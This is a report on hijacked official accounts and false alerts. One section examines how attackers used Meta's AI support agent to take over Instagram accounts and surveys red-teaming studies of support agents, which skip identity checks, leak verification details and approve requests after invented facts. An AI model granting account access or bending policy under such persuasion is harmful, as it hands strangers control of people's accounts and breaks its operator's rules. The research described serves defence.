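Meta is probably right, on the public evidence, that the immediate fault was mainly a missing address check rather than the language model's judgement. But all the technical evidence comes from the company, which had an interest in blaming ordinary code while it was introducing AI assistants across its apps. Records of the conversations would help to settle the question, because they could show whether the chatbot ever refused a request and then granted it, and whether anyone obtained a reset link without using the chatbot.

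### Lawsuits, inquiries and a possible relaunch

ClassActionU, a website that recruits people for lawsuits, invited affected users to seek compensation from Meta, but this does not show that anyone has sued. It is unclear whether a court or regulator has since taken up the breach, whether Meta has relaunched the tool, or what its promised review of account recovery on its other platforms found.

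## How AI support agents change the risk of takeover

An AI support agent combines a language model with tools. The model reads customers' messages and writes replies, and the tools are ordinary programs that look up or change accounts. The company also gives the model a written policy. When a customer asks for a new password, the model writes a short structured request that names a tool and fills in details such as the username. The company's software runs the tool, which resets the password, and returns the result to the model. The model then writes a reply explaining what happened.

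*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI telephone agents for a fictional bank. Each agent had five tools, including one that looked up a customer and one that could freeze, cancel or activate a card. Under the policy, the agent was supposed to reveal nothing until the caller had given the last four digits of a card, a name, and either the address or the phone number on file. The model could see the correct answers while it checked the caller's, so customer information was protected only if the model followed the policy.

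### Why the check belongs in ordinary code

A company can state a rule in the model's policy or build it into a tool. For example, a company may require that password reset links go only to the registered email address. If the reset tool accepts any address the model supplies, the model has to apply this rule correctly in every conversation. If the tool accepts only a username and looks up the address itself, nothing a customer writes can redirect the link.

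A language model is poorly suited to this decision because it processes the company's policy and the customer's message together, so the message can affect how it applies the policy. It may also answer the same request differently on another attempt. A comparison of two email addresses gives the same result every time, and engineers can test it before release. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposed security design for AI agents, states the principle as "the model proposes, the runtime disposes". In that design, a program outside the model checks every action that would move data, such as sending an email, before allowing it.

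Code enforces a rule as written, even if the rule is badly written. According to Meta, the Instagram takeovers happened because ordinary code failed to compare two addresses properly. Code also can't settle every case, such as when an owner has lost access to the registered mailbox. A language model can still explain the options and collect the evidence, as long as a separate system or a staff member decides whether the evidence is good enough.

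### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The term is much older than language models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a paper on such failures in AI agents, cites a 1988 article by N. Hardy with "the confused deputy" in its title.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which an employee without access to the personnel database asks an AI agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for its administrative work, so it looks up the salaries and gives them to the employee. It should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own.

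Account recovery is harder to fix in this way. Software can look up what the employee may see because the employee has logged in, but someone locked out of Instagram has not, so the agent can't act with that person's permissions. It has to use the platform's authority to help, and therefore needs proof of ownership first.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains how AI agents differ from older confused deputies. An agent's decisions are partly random, and its authority may pass through several people, programs and services. A malicious request can also be hidden in a document or email that the agent reads while doing another task. The Instagram attackers could make their request directly in the chat, so they did not need to hide it.

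### Persuasion or a missing check?

Threat researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as open to persuasion as human support staff, and he expected many more attacks like the one on Instagram. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Helpdesk Hijack* (2026) also treated the case as an example of a general danger of AI support systems.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the Instagram attack barely counted as prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text that overrides its instructions. In his view, the mistake was giving a support bot the power to hand over an account in a single exchange.

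A model that is harder to fool would help against persuasion, but it would not fix the missing address check that Meta blamed, which would have let thieves in through any interface. Goldin may still be right about other support agents, because many companies let the model decide whether a customer qualifies for something, and persuasion matters in those cases.

### How often support agents break the rules in tests

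Researchers have tested AI support agents by having people or other models play dishonest customers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the failures they look for. An agent may skip a required security question, open an account for someone who has given only a name, or make an exception because a customer pleads, threatens to complain or falsely claims authority.

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested simulated airline and shop agents that could use tools. An automated attacker studied the company's policy and planned how to get around it. For airline bookings, it succeeded against GPT-4o in 70% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer who simply asked. The shop agents did much better at enforcing a rule to confirm a customer's identity before taking sensitive actions. In *Language Model Agents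 Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) used 100 scripted messages across ten kinds of customer service and scored only the first reply. Those agents had no tools, so the study measured only what they agreed to do.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested something closer to account recovery. Its simulated bank agents had 17 tools and could check identities, change contact details, reset PINs and refer a case to a person. Nine of the 107 attacks were attempted account takeovers. Each of the four agents handled between three and eight of these safely, so even the best agent failed once. Nine cases are too few to rank the agents.

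In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models that approve or deny requests such as refunds and insurance claims. Each of the 130 requests lacked one required item, and the company's verified records showed that it was missing. The researchers varied what the customer wrote. The table shows the results when customers answered a refusal with an invented fact that would supply the missing item.

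| Test | Failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Nakash and colleagues, shop agents | Acted without the required identity check | 2.5–31.7% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Zhang | Went along with an improper request | 6.5–26.5% of first replies, depending on the model |
| Meyer and colleagues | Failed when a caller tried to bypass verification | 0–12% of calls, depending on the scenario |
| Meyer and colleagues | Failed when a caller probed for verification details | 61–67% of calls, depending on the scenario |
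| Pai and Xian | Did not handle a fraud attempt safely | 35.5–50.5% of attacks, depending on the model |
| Yao and colleagues, four model families | Approved a request after an invented fact | 14–95% of requests, depending on the model and its settings |
| Yao and colleagues, GPT-6.1-Sol | Approved a request after an invented fact | None |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks, attackers and definitions of failure. Most of the studies also used language models to judge the results. In Zhang's study, the judges were two of the models being tested. Pai and Xian's judge read only the conversation, so it could have missed an unsafe action that the agent took without mentioning it.

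The results from Meyer and colleagues show why refusing a request is not enough. Agents almost always turned away callers who claimed to be bank employees or to have already passed verification. But they often told callers which detail was wrong, or revealed a name or address. A caller could use that information to pass the check on a later attempt.

Yao and colleagues found that emotional appeals, insults and clever arguments hardly worked, raising wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. Plausible lies were much more effective. This partly supports Goldin, since the models accepted false claims, but it suggests that their main weakness is failing to separate what a customer says from what the company has verified. Falsely claiming a supervisor's approval worked well on only one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning switched on, which approved 42% of those requests.

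GPT-6.1-Sol's perfect score is encouraging, but the model ran only once on each case and had been used to help choose the cases. It was also the only frontier model in the study. Companies that answer millions of customers have a reason to use cheaper models, and most of the failures in the table came from older or cheaper ones.

Written instructions provide some protection. Telling the models that everything a customer writes is unverified cut the rate of wrong approvals after a refusal to 5.2% or less in three of the four model families. But this instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 reject more customers whose records did contain the missing item. In the airline tests by Nakash and colleagues, telling the models that policy outranked the customer's wishes was not enough. Yao and colleagues recommend verifying any new evidence in a separate step before the model can rely on it, which again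 puts the decision outside the conversation.

Passing a password or identity check does not establish what someone may do with an account. Pai and Xian summarise this as "authentication is not authorization". A former press officer, for example, can prove who they are and still have no right to use the ministry's account.

### AI agents compared with human support staff

None of these studies gave human staff the same tests, so they cannot show whether people or AI agents are easier to fool, but they do help compare how each fails.

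AI support is fast and cheap. Meyer and colleagues estimated that a call costs between 1.6 and 20.8 cents for the ten telephone agents they could price, excluding telephone charges and some server costs. A human agent paid $20 an hour would cost about 50 cents in wages for a 90-second call. An immediate answer could greatly help an office that loses its account at night. But a thief gets the same quick service, and an instant reset leaves the true owner no time to object.

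AI agents can handle the same request differently each time. One of the telephone agents varied by 17 percentage points between rounds in how many of the same 100 calls it handled correctly. An attacker can therefore benefit from trying again. In the shop tests by Nakash and colleagues, the automated attacker got past the weakest model's identity rule in 31.7% of single attempts, and in 46.7% of cases when it had four attempts. Callers can also keep ringing a human help desk until they reach a lenient employee, but an employee who becomes suspicious can warn colleagues, as some did during the 2020 attack on Twitter. An AI agent carries no such warning into later conversations unless the company has built a way to record suspicious requests and connect them with later ones.

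A model doesn't get tired during a long shift, and repeating a request does not alone seem to make it give in. When Yao and colleagues sent third and fourth messages to models that had kept refusing, they obtained one approval in 782 tries. Pressure can still make an agent skip a step. The bank's policy in *VAmoS Bench* required agents to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When an impatient caller tried to skip the offer, the agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly.

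An agent also needs to recognise when to involve a person. Contact centres measure "containment", the share of calls that an automated system resolves without handing them to staff. A company that rewards high containment gives its designers a reason to avoid handovers, including those that would have exposed a thief. Meta wrote in March 2026 that people would keep a key role in its riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. It did not mention restoring access to locked-out users, although a mistake there can give a stranger full control of the account.

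An agent with no one to consult may have no independent way to check a suspicion. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two AI agents correctly recognised an email as an attempt to manipulate them, but their check was circular because it relied on a Discord account that an attacker could have controlled. A human employee can make the same mistake, but can usually also phone someone to check.

The largest difference is that a single mistake can spread further. A deceived employee usually exposes the accounts that employee can reach. At Twitter in 2020 that was all of them, but the attackers still had to take over each account by hand. Everyone who learns about a flaw in an automated service can exploit it at the same time. Different companies' systems can also share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that year in which participants made 1.8 million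 attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

Central control also makes repairs faster. Meta could stop the Instagram attack for every account by switching off one tool, whereas a company with thousands of support staff has to retrain them. This advantage depends on the company noticing the problem, which took Meta 44 days.

### The password-recovery attack on X

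In early September 2026, attackers targeted account recovery on X without any known help from AI. From 1 September, users received password reset emails and codes they had not requested. Shakil (2026) reported in *Justice Department Pursuing Hackers Behind Attack On X Users* that the attempt targeted hundreds of thousands of people. The US attorney general, Todd Blanche, blamed "sophisticated cyber criminals" and said X had disrupted the attack, but gave no details.

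X had just made its payment service, X Money, widely available. X engineer Mridul Singhai said attackers seemed to believe the rollout would let them get into accounts, according to Malwarebytes' *X Money rollout linked to password-reset attacks* (2026). X said it had found no evidence of a breach or a successful takeover.

IntelFusions' *X blames password reset flood on payments launch* (2026) explained why the flood of emails did little damage. Anyone who knows a username or email address can request a reset, but completing it requires access to the inbox or phone number on file. On the evidence so far, X's system sent its links and codes to the registered owners, so the requests did not give the attackers control, whereas in the Instagram attack the link went to the wrong person.

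Blanche's word "sophisticated" is hard to assess. Sending reset requests in bulk takes only a simple program, though the attackers may have done more than he or X disclosed. Shakil mentions a worldwide surge in AI-driven attacks only as background, and none of the reports attributes any part of this attack to AI. Instagram users had received a similar flood of reset emails in January, when the company denied a breach and said it had fixed the issue, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Instagram users hit with influx of password reset emails*.

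A flood of genuine reset emails can still help attackers by making a fake one less noticeable. A press office that has received five real reset emails from X in a morning may not examine the sixth carefully.

### What Meta's figures leave out

Meta credits AI with large improvements in account security. In December 2025 it reported a fall of more than 30% in new hacks and a similar rise in the success rate of account recovery. In March 2026 it added that AI systems in early tests had helped cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. The systems also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that targeted people's login details and that none of Meta's review teams had caught.

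These improvements may be real, and AI is well suited to spotting suspicious patterns across billions of accounts. But Meta did not publish the number of hacks before or after the decline, so we cannot tell whether the 20,225 accounts in the Instagram breach would reverse much of the improvement or barely affect it. The December figures also predate the general release of the AI support assistant, so they cannot show whether the assistant made accounts safer.

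It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from AI. In the same announcement, Meta described passkeys, clearer recovery options and better warnings by text message and email, all of which could reduce hacking or help owners regain their accounts. A fair test would compare similar users with and without the AI systems over the same period, but Meta did not report one.

The 80% figure counts user reports, not impostor accounts. Reports could fall because there are fewer impostors, because Meta removes them sooner, or because people report them less often. The figure also covers only the most impersonated celebrities. A regional police chief or deputy minister has far fewer followers who would notice a fake, and there are far fewer examples for a detection system to learn from. The fall in hacking is an average across all users. Most of it could come from stopping crude attacks on ordinary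 accounts, with little change for officials targeted by a determined group.

A more serious gap in Meta's recovery figure is that the company does not explain how it confirms that a recovered account went back to its owner. In the simplest records, a thief who persuades the system to reset a password looks the same as a customer who received help. Judged by those records, a support agent that approved every request would have a perfect success rate. To judge whether AI has made recovery safer, outsiders would need to know how many accounts went to the wrong person and how many real owners the system turned away.

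## What the cases show about harm in a crisis

The table compares ten of the best-documented cases. Some of the correction times are only approximate.

| Case | Point of entry | Message | Role of AI | Correction time | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2013 | Probably a phished password | One line of text | None | 5 minutes | S&P 500 briefly down 0.93% |
| US Central Command, 2015 | Not disclosed | Threats, documents and videos | None | About 4½ hours to a formal statement | Frightened military families |
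| Qatar News Agency, 2017 | The agency's own system | Invented speech | None | Within 45 minutes | Almost two weeks of hostile coverage before a diplomatic break |
| Twitter, 2020 | Deceived platform staff | Cryptocurrency scam | None | Varied by account | About $118,000 stolen; weather accounts silenced |
| Ukraine 24 and Segodnya, 2022 | Hacked news outlets | Surrender order in text and video | Deepfake | Minutes after the channel announced the hack | None documented |
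| Pentagon image, 2023 | No takeover | Fake photograph | Image probably AI-generated | About 20 minutes | S&P 500 down about 0.3%, perhaps by chance |
| SEC, 2024 | SIM swap | Two sentences or less of text | None | 15 minutes | Bitcoin up 2.7%, then down nearly 6% |
| Polish Press Agency, 2024 | The agency's news service | False news report | None reported | 8 minutes, then a second false report | None documented |
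| False Marco Rubio, 2025 | No takeover | Private texts and voicemails | Cloned voice and generated text | Two to three weeks to a warning cable | None known |
| Instagram, 2026 | Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool (disputed for the Obama White House account) | Propaganda on two official accounts | AI support agent | Unclear; posts stayed up for hours | Up to 20,225 people's accounts entered |

AI had a known or probable part in four of the ten cases, but it helped attackers get into accounts only on Instagram. Most attackers relied on written text.

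The amount of harm does not closely match how long the correction took. The AP issued its denial after five minutes, but some traders had already sold at a loss. Qatar also reacted quickly, but this did not stop the hostile coverage. US Central Command took hours to issue a formal statement, but probably few readers mistook the hijackers' posts for its own.

### What the harm depends on

A false message does most of its harm through what people do before they learn that it is false. That depends on how many people see it, how many believe it, how soon they must act, what acting costs them, and how long the correction takes. As a rough guide:

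harm ≈ people who see the message × share who believe it × share of believers who act before a correction × average cost of acting

The Twitter scam of 2020 shows how quickly these factors can reduce the total harm. The hijacked accounts had many millions of followers, but only about 360 people paid. Cryptocurrency exchanges prevented most of the damage by blocking further transfers from people who still believed the scam.

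Whether a correction is fast enough depends on how soon people have to act. The false Polish report of 31 May 2024 announced a mobilisation starting on 1 July, so nobody had to act in the eight minutes before the agency withdrew it. Traders who want to profit from news have to act within seconds, so the AP's five minutes was a long time for them.

People also check more carefully when acting on a message would be a major burden. In February 2005 an erroneous alert on radio and television called for the immediate evacuation of all of Connecticut. Later studies found that residents stayed where they were, and the most common response was to change the channel or look for confirmation elsewhere.

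The formula leaves out harm that does not require many people to act. The threats posted from US Central Command's accounts frightened families who could do nothing about them. The Rubio impersonator needed to deceive only one foreign minister to put confidential exchanges at risk.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

The best evidence on how the public reacts to a false official warning comes from an accident. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, when tension between the United States and North Korea was high, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent this message to phones, televisions and radios across the state: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

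There was no missile. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, investigated the false alert. According to its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the state agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false and 38 minutes to send a correction through the phone and broadcast systems that had carried it.

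The agency had been running a drill during a change of shift. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified to a Senate committee for the FCC that the recording used to start the drill contained the word "exercise" three times but also the text of a live alert. The night supervisor mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor assumed that the night shift would run it, so nobody supervised the employee who received the recording. That employee believed the attack was real and sent the warning. Everyone else knew it was a drill, so requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert.

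The agency's checklist for the drill did not explain how to correct a false alert. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) notes that it also omitted the step of telling the public information officer. *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) reports that local officials believed they needed federal approval to cancel the warning. The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the long delay.

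Gissing and Avci wrote that a real missile would have struck within 12 to 15 minutes. The first official denial therefore came around the time people expected the missile to land, and by then most had already decided what to do.

### What people in Hawaii did

Although the alert came through the genuine warning system, in the correct format and at a plausible moment, only 28% of respondents to a later survey said they had initially believed it, while 45% had been unsure and 27% had not believed it. By then respondents knew the alert had been false, so some may have remembered being more sceptical than they were.

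Many people looked for more information before acting. In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) asked residents what they had done and how they had felt. Most had not immediately sought shelter, according to *Don't panic*, the University of Georgia's summary of the study. They had checked news outlets and social media and watched what others were doing, which disaster researchers call "social milling".

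Gissing and Avci's results agree fairly well with these findings, although they come from media interviews, and journalists may have preferred to interview people with dramatic stories. Of the 207 interviewees who had received the warning, 136 had taken protective action, but Gissing and Avci counted calling or texting other people, packing supplies and gathering family members. No more than about 70 people, or a third, described trying to reach shelter.

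An estimated 64 of the 207 may not have tried to check the warning. Another 16 did nothing, seven of them because they thought nothing could be done. Four decided that the alert was false because they had heard no sirens. They were right, but the sirens might also have failed in a real attack.

FCC officials told Congress that the alert had caused "widespread panic", but the University of Georgia's summary says it did not. Part of the disagreement is about what "panic" means. Disaster researchers usually reserve the word for irrational flight, and most people in Hawaii behaved sensibly given what they knew, though many were terrified. In the interviews, 51 people described themselves as fearful and 21 as panicked, and 26 had seen others crying.

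That fear outlasted the correction. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver, psychologists at the University of California, Irvine, estimated anxiety from the words in 1.2 million tweets that 14,830 people posted from six weeks before the alert until 18 days after it. UC Irvine (2019) reported that anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the official all-clear, or about 9% over the 38 minutes. In some people it stayed high for at least two days. The British Psychological Society added that the lasting increase was greatest among those who had seemed least anxious before the alert.

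These people all followed Hawaiian organisations on Twitter, so they were better placed than most to see an early denial. The agency and a member of Congress, Tulsi Gabbard, both posted one, and 35,000 users shared the denials. Silver was surprised that anxiety persisted anyway, and noted that some people did not know whether to believe the corrections. However, the words in tweets measure fear only indirectly, and people may have kept writing about the alert after they had calmed down.

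The early denials did help. In the DeYoung survey, 16% of respondents had seen Gabbard's tweet and shared it, which spread the news to people who did not use Twitter. Among the interviewees who told reporters how they learned the truth, 21 mentioned social media and 12 mentioned the official text message.

### How a hijacked account differs

The Hawaii alert reached far more people, far faster, than a post on a hijacked account normally would. Phone companies and most broadcasters passed it on within seconds, and McGinnis explained that neither the phone nor the broadcast alert system lets them question an alert. People received it without having to follow the agency or open an app. A social media post reaches fewer people at first and spreads as others share it, which gives doubters time to reply. People in Hawaii therefore probably reacted more strongly than people would to a similar post.

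In another respect, the accident was easier to handle than a hijacking, because the agency never lost control of its channels. It could have corrected the alert within a minute or two if it had prepared a message and known it was allowed to send it. The owner of a hijacked account may be unable to post a denial there, and the hijacker can contradict any denial or repeat the false message, as the Polish Press Agency's attackers did.

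The source of the mistake also affects how people feel afterwards. Murthy and colleagues analyzed 14,530 tweets and found that, after the correction, many users blamed the agency and asked how they could trust it again. People may forgive an agency more readily if a criminal impersonated it than if its own employee frightened them, or they may conclude that an agency that cannot protect its account cannot protect them. We cannot tell from the Hawaii studies which reaction is more common.

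### When people disbelieve a true message

A false alert can do its worst damage later, if people ignore a real one. The head of the FCC's public safety bureau argued in testimony, *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018), that Hawaii's "cry of 'wolf'" had damaged the credibility of alerts. Some residents surveyed by DeYoung and colleagues no longer trusted their local government to handle an emergency. But DeYoung also pointed out that wider disaster research has found that false alarms generally do not make people disregard later warnings. Her respondents said they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning, so the loss of trust may be limited to warnings about the same kind of danger.

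How much doubt about a warning matters depends on the recommended action. Acting makes sense if the chance that the warning is true, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, is greater than the burden of acting. If the burden of taking shelter is a thousandth of the harm it would prevent in a real attack, sheltering is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above one in a thousand. A few hijackings are unlikely to reduce the chance below that. Leaving home for several days is a much greater burden, so the same loss of trust could lead many people to stay.

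AI gives people another reason to doubt real messages. In the experiments on deepfake video, viewers called at least a fifth of genuine clips fake, even when nobody had mentioned deepfakes beforehand. An official who records an urgent appeal can therefore expect some of the audience to wonder whether it is real, especially if few people in the audience know the official's face or voice.

Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment showed that general warnings about deepfakes can add to the problem, and an experiment by Grohmann and colleagues showed that politicians can benefit from calling genuine footage fake. But both experiments were about scandals. Nobody seems to have tested whether warnings about deepfakes make people slower to obey a real evacuation order, and emergency planners would find that more useful to know.

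People sometimes suspect a hijacking that never happened. During the war with Iran in 2026, the White House posted strange clips on its X account, and several users asked whether someone had hacked it. MEAWW's *Fact Check* found no credible evidence of a hack. In November 2026, social media users cited a routine test of the US federal alert system, a nationwide halt to flights and some banking disruptions as signs of a coordinated cyberattack. Federal officials found no connection. Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, cautioned that attention to such posts does not mean many people believe them.

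### Hijacked alerts and accounts in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have also broken into emergency alert systems. In February 2013, hackers accessed the alert equipment of five American television stations and interrupted programmes with a warning that the dead were attacking the living. A much larger case occurred in Brazil in 2026.

In the early hours of Saturday 20 June, someone compromised the platform that Brazil's national civil defence service uses to send alerts to phones. The intruder sent an "extreme" alert containing little more than a misspelling of the Portuguese word for misanthropy, according to SC Media's *Brazil’s emergency alert system investigated after ‘extreme’ fake alert sent* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Alien Invasion Phone Alert Hoax Exposes Emergency System Hack* (2026) also describes warnings of an alien attack. The civil defence service estimated that about 30 million people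 across seven states and the Federal District had received a false alert, ISTOÉ's *Alertas Falsos Defesa Civil* (2026) reported.

Few people can have believed these messages, so the Brazilian case shows how far an intruder can reach but not how the public would respond to a plausible warning. Jornal de Brasília's *PF apura ataque hacker que disparou alerta falso da Defesa Civil* (2026) reported that the authorities took the alert system offline after the intrusion. While it was down, they could not use it to warn anyone of a real flood or landslide. Twitter had similarly silenced weather offices in 2020 while it dealt with a scam. Brazilian officials thought the attacker came from outside the government, and the federal police began an investigation.

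IBTimes UK argued that the American phone alert system relies on trust in much the same way as Brazil's, and reported that the FCC was about to vote on a fix. This is a reason for other countries to take the Brazilian case seriously, though the two systems may not share the exact weakness the intruder used.

Genuine warning systems also keep sending false alerts by accident. In July 2026, people in central Israel received alerts of an incoming missile attack, and the army attributed the alerts to a technical error, according to Israel National News' *Panic in central Israel* (2026). Lacsina reported in *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction* that the United Arab Emirates also blamed a malfunction for false alerts. People who receive such a message cannot tell whether an enemy, a criminal or a software fault caused it, and in the first few minutes the authorities may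 not know either.

Attackers have also hijacked several other trusted channels during wars. When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, users of BadeSaba, an Iranian prayer-time app with more than 5 million downloads, received notifications that read "Help has arrived!" Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune that the messages called for a "People's Army" to defend Iranians. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) reported that the messages also urged members of Iran's army to surrender, and that attackers compromised pro-government news agencies and took over television stations. BadeSaba is not an official channel, but its users had allowed it to send them notifications every day.

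Nobody claimed responsibility for the app. In *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*, Schneier (2026) thought a government was most likely behind it because the messages came so quickly after the first strikes. He could imagine that the United States or Israel had gained access earlier and kept it until it became useful. If he is right, the case supports the suspicion that governments sometimes hold such access in reserve. It is unclear whether any soldier surrendered because of the messages.

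In May 2025, after a night of heavy fire between India and Pakistan, the X account of Pakistan's Economic Affairs Division asked foreign partners for more loans and said that the enemy had inflicted "heavy losses". The post appeared at 9:01 a.m., and the information ministry called it fake within an hour, according to Outlook Business' *Pakistan Govt Asks for Foreign Loan Amid Conflict with India*. Dawn's *Ministry of Economic Affairs’ X account hacked* (2025) reported that a ministry had told Reuters it was trying to have the account "switched off", which suggests that its staff could not delete the post. No lender would send money because of a tweet, so the denial came soon enough to prevent a financial loss. But the claim of heavy losses was useful to Pakistan's opponents even if nobody acted on it, and Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, put in its headline that the government "later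 claims" a hack.

*Cyberattack Targets Syrian State Accounts as War Escalates*, by Al Ibrahim and Bassiki, reports that hijackers briefly took over at least ten official Syrian accounts on X as conflict in the region escalated. Syria's communications ministry announced the loss on Facebook. Having a second platform helped, as it did when a Space Force official lost his Instagram account in 2026, but losing ten accounts at once removes many of the places where people would look for a denial.

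### Is the record a guide to the future?

Most cases are less alarming than the New York regulators' warning after the Twitter takeover. Hijackings have usually lasted minutes or hours, the messages have often been crude, and the accounts' owners have soon disowned them. Apart from the brief market moves and the quarrel with Qatar, it is hard to find a hijacking that changed what many people did.

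This is partly because scammers and pranksters carried out most of them. But attackers with political aims also got into the Polish Press Agency, Ukraine 24 and the Iranian app, and none of them is known to have persuaded many people to act. The general obstacle seems to be that people look for confirmation of an extraordinary order, and a hijacker who controls one channel usually cannot supply it on the others. Even Hawaii's alert, which officials really did send, left most survey respondents unconvinced at first.

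Attackers may also be satisfied without deceiving anyone. In remarks relayed by the Washington Examiner, Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert described Iran's frequent but low-impact digital attacks as a way to show people on another continent that Iran can still reach them. An attacker with that aim succeeds once newspapers report the hijacking, and so has little reason to write a more believable message.

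There are two good reasons not to rely too much on this record, though. It contains few cases in which a plausible message required the public to act within minutes, which is when a correction is least useful. The absence of known deaths is also weak evidence against rare disasters. If a hundred hijackings caused no deaths, the risk of a fatal outcome could still be almost 3% each time, because at that risk there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no deaths in a hundred hijackings. There have probably been many more than a hundred hijackings of official accounts, which would lower the upper limit on the risk, but there seems to be no reliable count.

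Language models can now produce polished messages in any language at almost no cost, and a flaw in an automated support service can expose thousands of accounts at once. But AI has so far helped attackers less in getting independent sources to confirm their claims.

The typical hijacking will probably remain a short embarrassment, as it has been in the past, but past cases are a poor guide to how bad the worst one could be. The harm in a bad case would depend heavily on how quickly the real authority could reach the same audience and be believed. Officials in Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct the false missile alert of 2018 even though no attacker was interfering, partly because they were waiting for permission.

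## How official accounts can be protected and who is responsible

No single party can protect an official account. Better login security would probably have prevented the 2024 takeover of the SEC's account, but Barack Obama's staff could not have prevented the 2020 takeover of his Twitter account, because the attackers used Twitter's own tools. The law mostly deals with the attackers and imposes much less on the platforms.

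### What account holders can do

The fullest American advice is CISA's *Social Media Account Protection* (2021), a guide for federal agencies that also suits state and local governments and companies. For 2FA, it recommends physical security keys over apps that generate codes, because the keys work only on the genuine site. It advises against codes sent by text message or email if the platform offers something stronger. Passkeys, which offer similar protection to security keys, became common only after CISA wrote the guide.

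Any form of 2FA would probably have protected the Instagram accounts in 2026, but the SEC, which lost control of its phone number, needed a security key or an authenticator app. Security keys and passkeys would also defeat the fake login pages that Ghostwriter uses to collect codes. The AP could not have used 2FA in April 2013 because Twitter did not introduce it until the following month.

A stronger login does not stop attackers who bypass the login page, as happened in the 2020 Twitter attack and the hacks of the Qatari and Polish news agencies. An office can also lose this protection without noticing, as the SEC did.

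CISA also recommends limiting access to a few people, each with a personal login and a defined role. The office can then remove a departing employee without changing everyone's password, and see who published what. No published investigation of the cases in this report traces a takeover to a shared password, so it is unclear whether personal logins would have stopped any of them. At the SEC, someone assigned to check the account's settings might have noticed the missing 2FA. But an office with only one administrator can't respond quickly if that person is asleep when someone hijacks the account. The US government's *Social media cyber-vandalism toolkit* therefore recommends allowing more than one administrator and designating a backup. It also tells agencies to set up accounts with official .gov or .mil addresses, which keeps password reset links out of private mailboxes.

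Outside apps connected to official accounts need the same attention. In March 2017, attackers broke into Twitter Counter, an analytics service, and used it to post swastikas and Turkish-language insults from accounts including those of the European Parliament and Amnesty International. CISA advises approving each outside app, reviewing its permissions and removing unnecessary apps. Following that advice would have protected any office that had stopped using Twitter Counter.

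Parts of the guide are out of date. It recommends changing passwords at set intervals, but NIST now tells services to require a change only when there is evidence of a compromise. The CISA (2021) web page announcing the guide now carries a notice that it may not reflect current policy.

The guide also does not cover dormant accounts, such as the Obama White House account that hackers defaced in 2026. Closing such an account leaves nothing to hijack, but it removes a public record, and on some platforms a stranger may later be able to register the name. If the account stays open, somebody has to keep its 2FA and recovery address up to date, unless the platform blocks all logins, as Instagram does for the memorialised accounts of people who have died. Locking the accounts of past administrations in this way would probably have prevented the defacement, provided that the recovery system could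 not bypass the lock.

### What platforms can do

Meta promised to fix the faulty address check, which was the most urgent repair after the Instagram takeovers. When it launched the assistant in March, Meta had said it was "rigorously testing" its AI support systems, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*, but it evidently missed the fault. Platforms therefore need a second safeguard that still works when the first has an undiscovered flaw.

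One such barrier is a waiting period. When someone asks to recover a high-risk account, the platform could alert every contact on file and wait a day before granting access. This might have saved the accounts of the SEC and John Bentivegna of the Space Force by giving their staff time to object. The delay would have stopped the 2020 attack only if Twitter had also applied it to its employees' tools.

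Platforms can limit what a hijacker posts during the wait by requiring little proof to freeze an account and much more to hand someone control of it. Little proof is needed for a freeze because the platform can easily reverse a mistake. A freeze can still do harm, as when Twitter silenced weather offices during a tornado warning, and an impostor might request one to stop a real warning. The platform should therefore accept freeze requests only from contacts that the office registered in advance.

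Human review helps only if the reviewer has better evidence than the claimant's word. Callers deceived Twitter's staff in 2020, but a reviewer who rings a number a ministry registered a year earlier is much harder to fool. This would not be practical for billions of users, but it could be for ministries, regulators and emergency services, many of which X has already identified to give them grey checkmarks.

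CISA tells agencies to include the platforms' contact details in their incident plans. A direct line to the platform could have shortened several of the known takeovers, though it would not have prevented any. Pakistan's Economic Affairs Division was apparently unable to delete the false post of May 2025, and the pro-Iranian posts on Instagram stayed up for hours. The line has to reach someone with the power to act, even at night. Small public bodies are less likely than national governments to have such a contact, although a false evacuation order from a town's police force could be just as dangerous to its residents.

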